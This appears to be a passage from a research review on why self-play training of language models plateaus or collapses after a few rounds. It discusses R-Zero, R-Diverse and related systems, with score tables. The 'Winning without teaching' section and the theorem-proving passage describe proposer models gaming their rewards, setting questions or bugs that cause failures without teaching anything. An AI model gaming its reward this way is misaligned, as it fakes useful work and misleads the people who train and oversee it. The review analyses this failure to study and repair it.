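Taken strictly, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The paper therefore adds a version that limits how much one update can raise the total probability of answers that are each below a small probability threshold, though many updates together could still raise it a great deal. The argument also applies to each problem separately, while in a neural network, practice on one problem changes the answers to others. It gives a reason to expect sharpening, but doesn't prove that self-play can do nothing else.

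The study did not test R-Zero, but R-Zero's majority vote gives a more direct reason to expect sharpening, because the solver learns to give in one attempt the answer it already gives most often over many. Deng and colleagues analyse an idealised version of DEO in which training never changes the model's most likely answer to a question. Under their assumptions, single-attempt accuracy moves towards the initial model's majority-vote accuracy. They say their analysis does not cover "the acquisition of answers the initial model could not produce".

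Sharpening could even explain the large gain on multiplication in Self-Questioning Language Models. The starting model was right 79.1% of the time. If its mistakes on a given problem vary from one attempt to the next, the correct product will usually win the majority vote. Training the model to match that vote could then raise accuracy to 94.8% by making the model more consistent, without teaching it to multiply numbers it could not multiply before. Comparing the trained model's accuracy with that of the starting model's majority vote would test this.

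Scores can also rise because a model learns to finish in time. Tests cut answers off after a fixed number of tokens, and an answer without a final line usually counts as wrong. To separate this effect from better reasoning, Liu and colleagues repeat the comparison between trained models and their base models with a longer limit. If the trained model's lead shrinks, part of it came from finishing in time. Their comparison includes MM-Zero, a related self-play system for images and text that also uses majority votes.

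Self-Questioning Language Models could have the same problem, because Chen and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens for arithmetic and 3,072 for algebra. Rewarding correct format also encourages the model to finish, since an answer that is cut off has no properly formatted result. This may partly explain why the format reward alone added 11.3 points on linear equations.

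## Why improvement stops or reverses after a few rounds

R-Zero's scores rise for a few rounds and then fall. Wrong labels and repetitive questions both seem to contribute, but neither explains the whole decline. The most promising fixes give the training loop something it cannot produce itself, such as a program that runs code. Even then, scores can level off instead of continuing to improve.

Huang and colleagues continued training beyond the three rounds used for their main results. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored highest after the first round. The 4B model's score rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth. Larger models took longer to decline, but every size tested eventually did. The table shows the 4B model's average maths score and the percentage of majority-vote labels that were correct after each round, and includes a variant in which both roles share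 one model's weights.

| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

By round four, the two-model version had lost about 40% of its gain, though it was still about four points above the untrained model.

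The other two systems of 2025 have no record comparable to R-Zero's. Chen and colleagues stopped training Self-Questioning Language Models after 100 steps. Kuba and colleagues claim that Language Self-Play training can continue indefinitely, but they publish no scores by iteration to support this. They may mean only that the game did not degenerate into nonsense, not that the model kept improving.

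### Wrong labels and shared weights

As the questions get harder, the solver's majority vote becomes less reliable. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver from round one got 59% of the first-round questions right but only 47% of the third-round ones. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63% over the same rounds. A second check, with Gemini and 500 questions, produced the lower figures in the table. The two checks differ by 14 points for round three, so the exact label accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply in both.

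The 0.6B model improved in round one, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and declined in round two, when 53.4% were. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of such declines, because they mistakenly pair the 0.6B model's decline with the 70.6% figure. The 4B model still gives weaker support for their doubt. It improved in round three with only 48.8% of its labels correct, so no single level of label accuracy marks the point where training starts to do harm.

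When one model plays both roles, its score peaks in the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Its labels are also worse from the start, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sharing weights from that of bad labels. Other systems, in which a program checks the tasks, train one model in both roles for much longer without a collapse. Sharing weights may therefore be harmful mainly when the model also has to supply the labels.

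### Questions that repeat themselves

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only questions in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds without penalty. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share that repeated an earlier question rose from 71% to 84% during training. R-Zero's penalty fell over the same period, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied.

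R-Diverse compares questions by how they are solved. A separate 7B coding model turns each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits produces similar code to one about cars and wheels. Another network measures how similar the functions are. The proposer loses reward when its questions resemble those from any earlier round, and the solver also practises on some of those old questions.

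With these changes, R-Diverse raised the 4B model's maths average to 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five. In the same tests, R-Zero fell from 49.1 after round three to 42.9 after round five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.58. At 8B, R-Diverse reached 56.46 after five rounds and R-Zero ended at 53.1. Removing the memory of earlier rounds cut the 4B result to 49.62, which suggests that repetition across rounds hurts performance. The changes rely on two outside models, though neither supplies answers.

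Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that most of the narrowing happens between rounds one and two. Their version of R-Zero differs from the original in rewarding the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote. Between those two rounds, average accuracy on new questions rose from 50% to 86% for the 4B solver and from 71% to 92% for the 8B solver. Most questions had become too easy to pass the filter, which has an upper limit of 70% accuracy. By round five, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions passed. A standard measure of repeated wording stayed flat throughout.

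To keep the questions varied, Dineen and colleagues block a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, apart from the tokens it needs for formatting. The blocked tokens change with every batch, so the proposer cannot settle on one set of phrases. After five rounds with 25% blocked, the 8B model averaged 43.8 on six maths tests, compared with 39.4 without blocking and 38.9 before any training. Blocking 25% also made the 4B model's questions more varied, but its score fell from 38.3 to 36.5, so variety alone is not enough. Blocking 15% raised the 4B model's score slightly, to 39.3.

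Dineen and colleagues also tested whether the questions were useful for training once those with unreliable answers were removed. They took the round-five questions from the 8B runs, kept only the 20% to 31% of each set whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained fresh 4B models on them. The average score rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with the ordinary questions and to 41.3 with the more varied ones, so even the narrower set improved a fresh model considerably after filtering.

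### Nothing new to learn

A loop may also stall because each round contains little that the previous round did not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measure this with a small language model of 160 million parameters. They train it on the previous round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the text of both rounds. Its error on a text, *ℓ*, is the average negative log-probability it gives each token. The "learnable information gain" of a round is

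gain = average *ℓ* for this round − average *ℓ* for the previous round

If the error is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new text, the gain is 0.3. If the new round repeats the old patterns, the gain is close to zero.

In a 15-round run with a 4B model, the gain reached zero in round three and accuracy peaked at 42.99% in round four, then fell to 28.93% by round fifteen. Wang and colleagues call this run R-Zero in one passage, but elsewhere they describe it as their own simpler loop, which checks answers against the true ones and doesn't use R-Zero's question selection or reward design. If the second description is right, wrong labels cannot explain the decline.

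The model also lost solutions it could once find. Given eight attempts at each problem, it solved 75.4% at least once in round four but only 55.6% in round fifteen. The number of different correct solution paths per problem fell by almost half. Accuracy on a single attempt fell too, so the change goes beyond sharpening, which would make a model more reliable on a single attempt.

Wang and colleagues ran several published methods for 15 rounds too:

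| Method (4B model) | Best score | Round of best score | Score after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 42.99 | 4 | 28.93 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 48.27 | 9 | 41.58 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 | 9 | 44.32 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 | 8 | 45.47 |

R-Zero lasts until round nine here, compared with round three in Huang and colleagues' test. The training settings differ, so the method alone doesn't determine the number of good rounds. R-Diverse also declines, but its original five-round runs were too short to show this. The table is more reliable for comparing rounds than for judging a model's ability. Wang and colleagues label these scores as accuracy on the MATH test, but their main results give the untrained model 67.96 on a 500-problem version of that test.

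Across six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. This drop is a useful warning, but it doesn't establish why improvement stops. The measure responds to unfamiliar text, so a round full of novel nonsense would score well. A loss of variety can also lower the score enough to hide a real change in content, because more uniform text is easier to predict.

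The measure works about as well as ordinary testing for deciding when to stop. Stopping after two consecutive rounds of low gain gave an average score of 46.32 across the six methods, compared with 39.01 after round fifteen. Using scores on held-out problems to decide did slightly better, at 47.01, but requires problems with known answers.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Suppose each round uses only the current model and random sampling, with no outside check. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

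*I*(new model; skill) ≤ *I*(current model; skill)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. The loop can preserve or lose the information the model has about the target skill, but cannot add to it.

The inequality implies a ceiling but doesn't determine how far below it a model starts, so there may still be room to improve. Self-play could turn information already in the model's weights into a skill it can use, just as a person who knows the rules of long multiplication has all the information needed to work out any product but still gets better with practice.

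Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, estimate how much reusable structure a particular model can learn from the data with limited computing power. They base the estimate on the extra prediction error the model makes while learning. In coding self-play modelled on Absolute Zero, the estimated amount of learnable structure fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing. They conclude that sustained self-play needs new information from outside and a model whose capacity grows. Their experiments are small, and they acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated.

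### Winning without teaching

In Go, a player who keeps winning has found real weaknesses in the opponent's play. Dineen and colleagues point out that a proposer writing in ordinary language has no comparable constraint. It can earn its reward from questions that reliably cause errors or disagreement, even if they aren't hard in a useful way.

In an extreme case, the proposer could ask whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. R-Zero could give this question its full difficulty reward, but the solver would learn only to always say "heads". A more capable proposer could disguise the same trick in many different questions.

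Running code does not remove the problem. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026), Wei, Sun and colleagues train one model to insert bugs into real software and repair them. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds sometimes, but rarely. A bug that the solver fixes 10% of the time gives the proposer a reward of 0.82 out of a possible 1, whether the solver fails because it lacks a skill or because the fix depends on luck. An appendix discusses theoretical strategies the proposer could use to maximise this reward.

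The reward for difficulty had little effect. Wei and colleagues also trained a version that rewarded the proposer just for creating a valid bug, and it performed almost as well. They suspect that a single success rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn what makes a bug instructive. The prompt mattered more. When it simply asked for a bug, the model tended to change one line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking the model to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes produced more useful practice.

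### What outside help can repair

Some fixes add human material to the training loop. R-Few adds a small amount of human supervision to R-Zero-style training, and SPICE has the proposer write questions based on documents. According to Wei and colleagues, SPICE improves general reasoning more than self-play without documents. Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed collection of documents is also limiting, because the system cannot look for new material as the solver improves.

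Training on questions from an outside source can help even when the model has to produce its own answers. After their stopping rule ended self-play, Wang and colleagues continued training on questions from public maths collections, discarding the published solutions and letting the model produce its own. The 4B model's maths average rose from 53.55 to 55.67. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, but the result is consistent with self-play having run out of useful questions.

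Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of an outside check in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a 4B model to write short Python programs and predict their output, using the same weights for both roles. As in Absolute Zero, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave consistent output. They rewarded the solver either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always return a single whole number.

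| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Correct output | Off | Below 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | Below 0.01 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. This suggests that a vote can be good enough when every question has a definite answer. R-Zero cannot guarantee that its questions have definite answers, because its filter measures only how often the solver's answers agree.

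Without the filter, even a reward for correct output failed in Python. The proposer began writing programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python stores items, so there was no stable answer to learn. The tiny language rules out such programs, and the same reward kept accuracy there near its starting level. In Python, accuracy was still 0.65 when the filter let through 20% of the faulty programs, but it dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

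The filter prevented a collapse, but the model still stopped improving at about step 440 in runs of up to 700 steps. It had learned quickly for about the first 160 steps and more slowly after that. By the late stages, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training pool. Loosening the filter after 150 steps did not restart progress and eventually made the results worse.

Proof checkers test correctness even more strictly, but they do not measure whether a theorem is worth proving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey and colleagues, 2026) traced the plateau in long theorem-proving runs to a proposer that had learned to exploit its reward. To address this, the paper adds a third role, the Guide, which scores problems for relevance. J-Zero instead trains a reward model alongside the other roles, and its scores rose through at least ten rounds. Rounds differ in size between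 systems, so this number cannot be compared directly with R-Zero's three or nine.

Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write software, and its scores rose steadily. It gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it also scored higher than a model trained on the same software with human-written problem descriptions and tests.

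Fresh tasks were important to that result, since a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept creating new ones. The model also had far more material for creating bugs than R-Zero has for writing questions, because each bug started from a real codebase with existing functions, tests and a history of changes.
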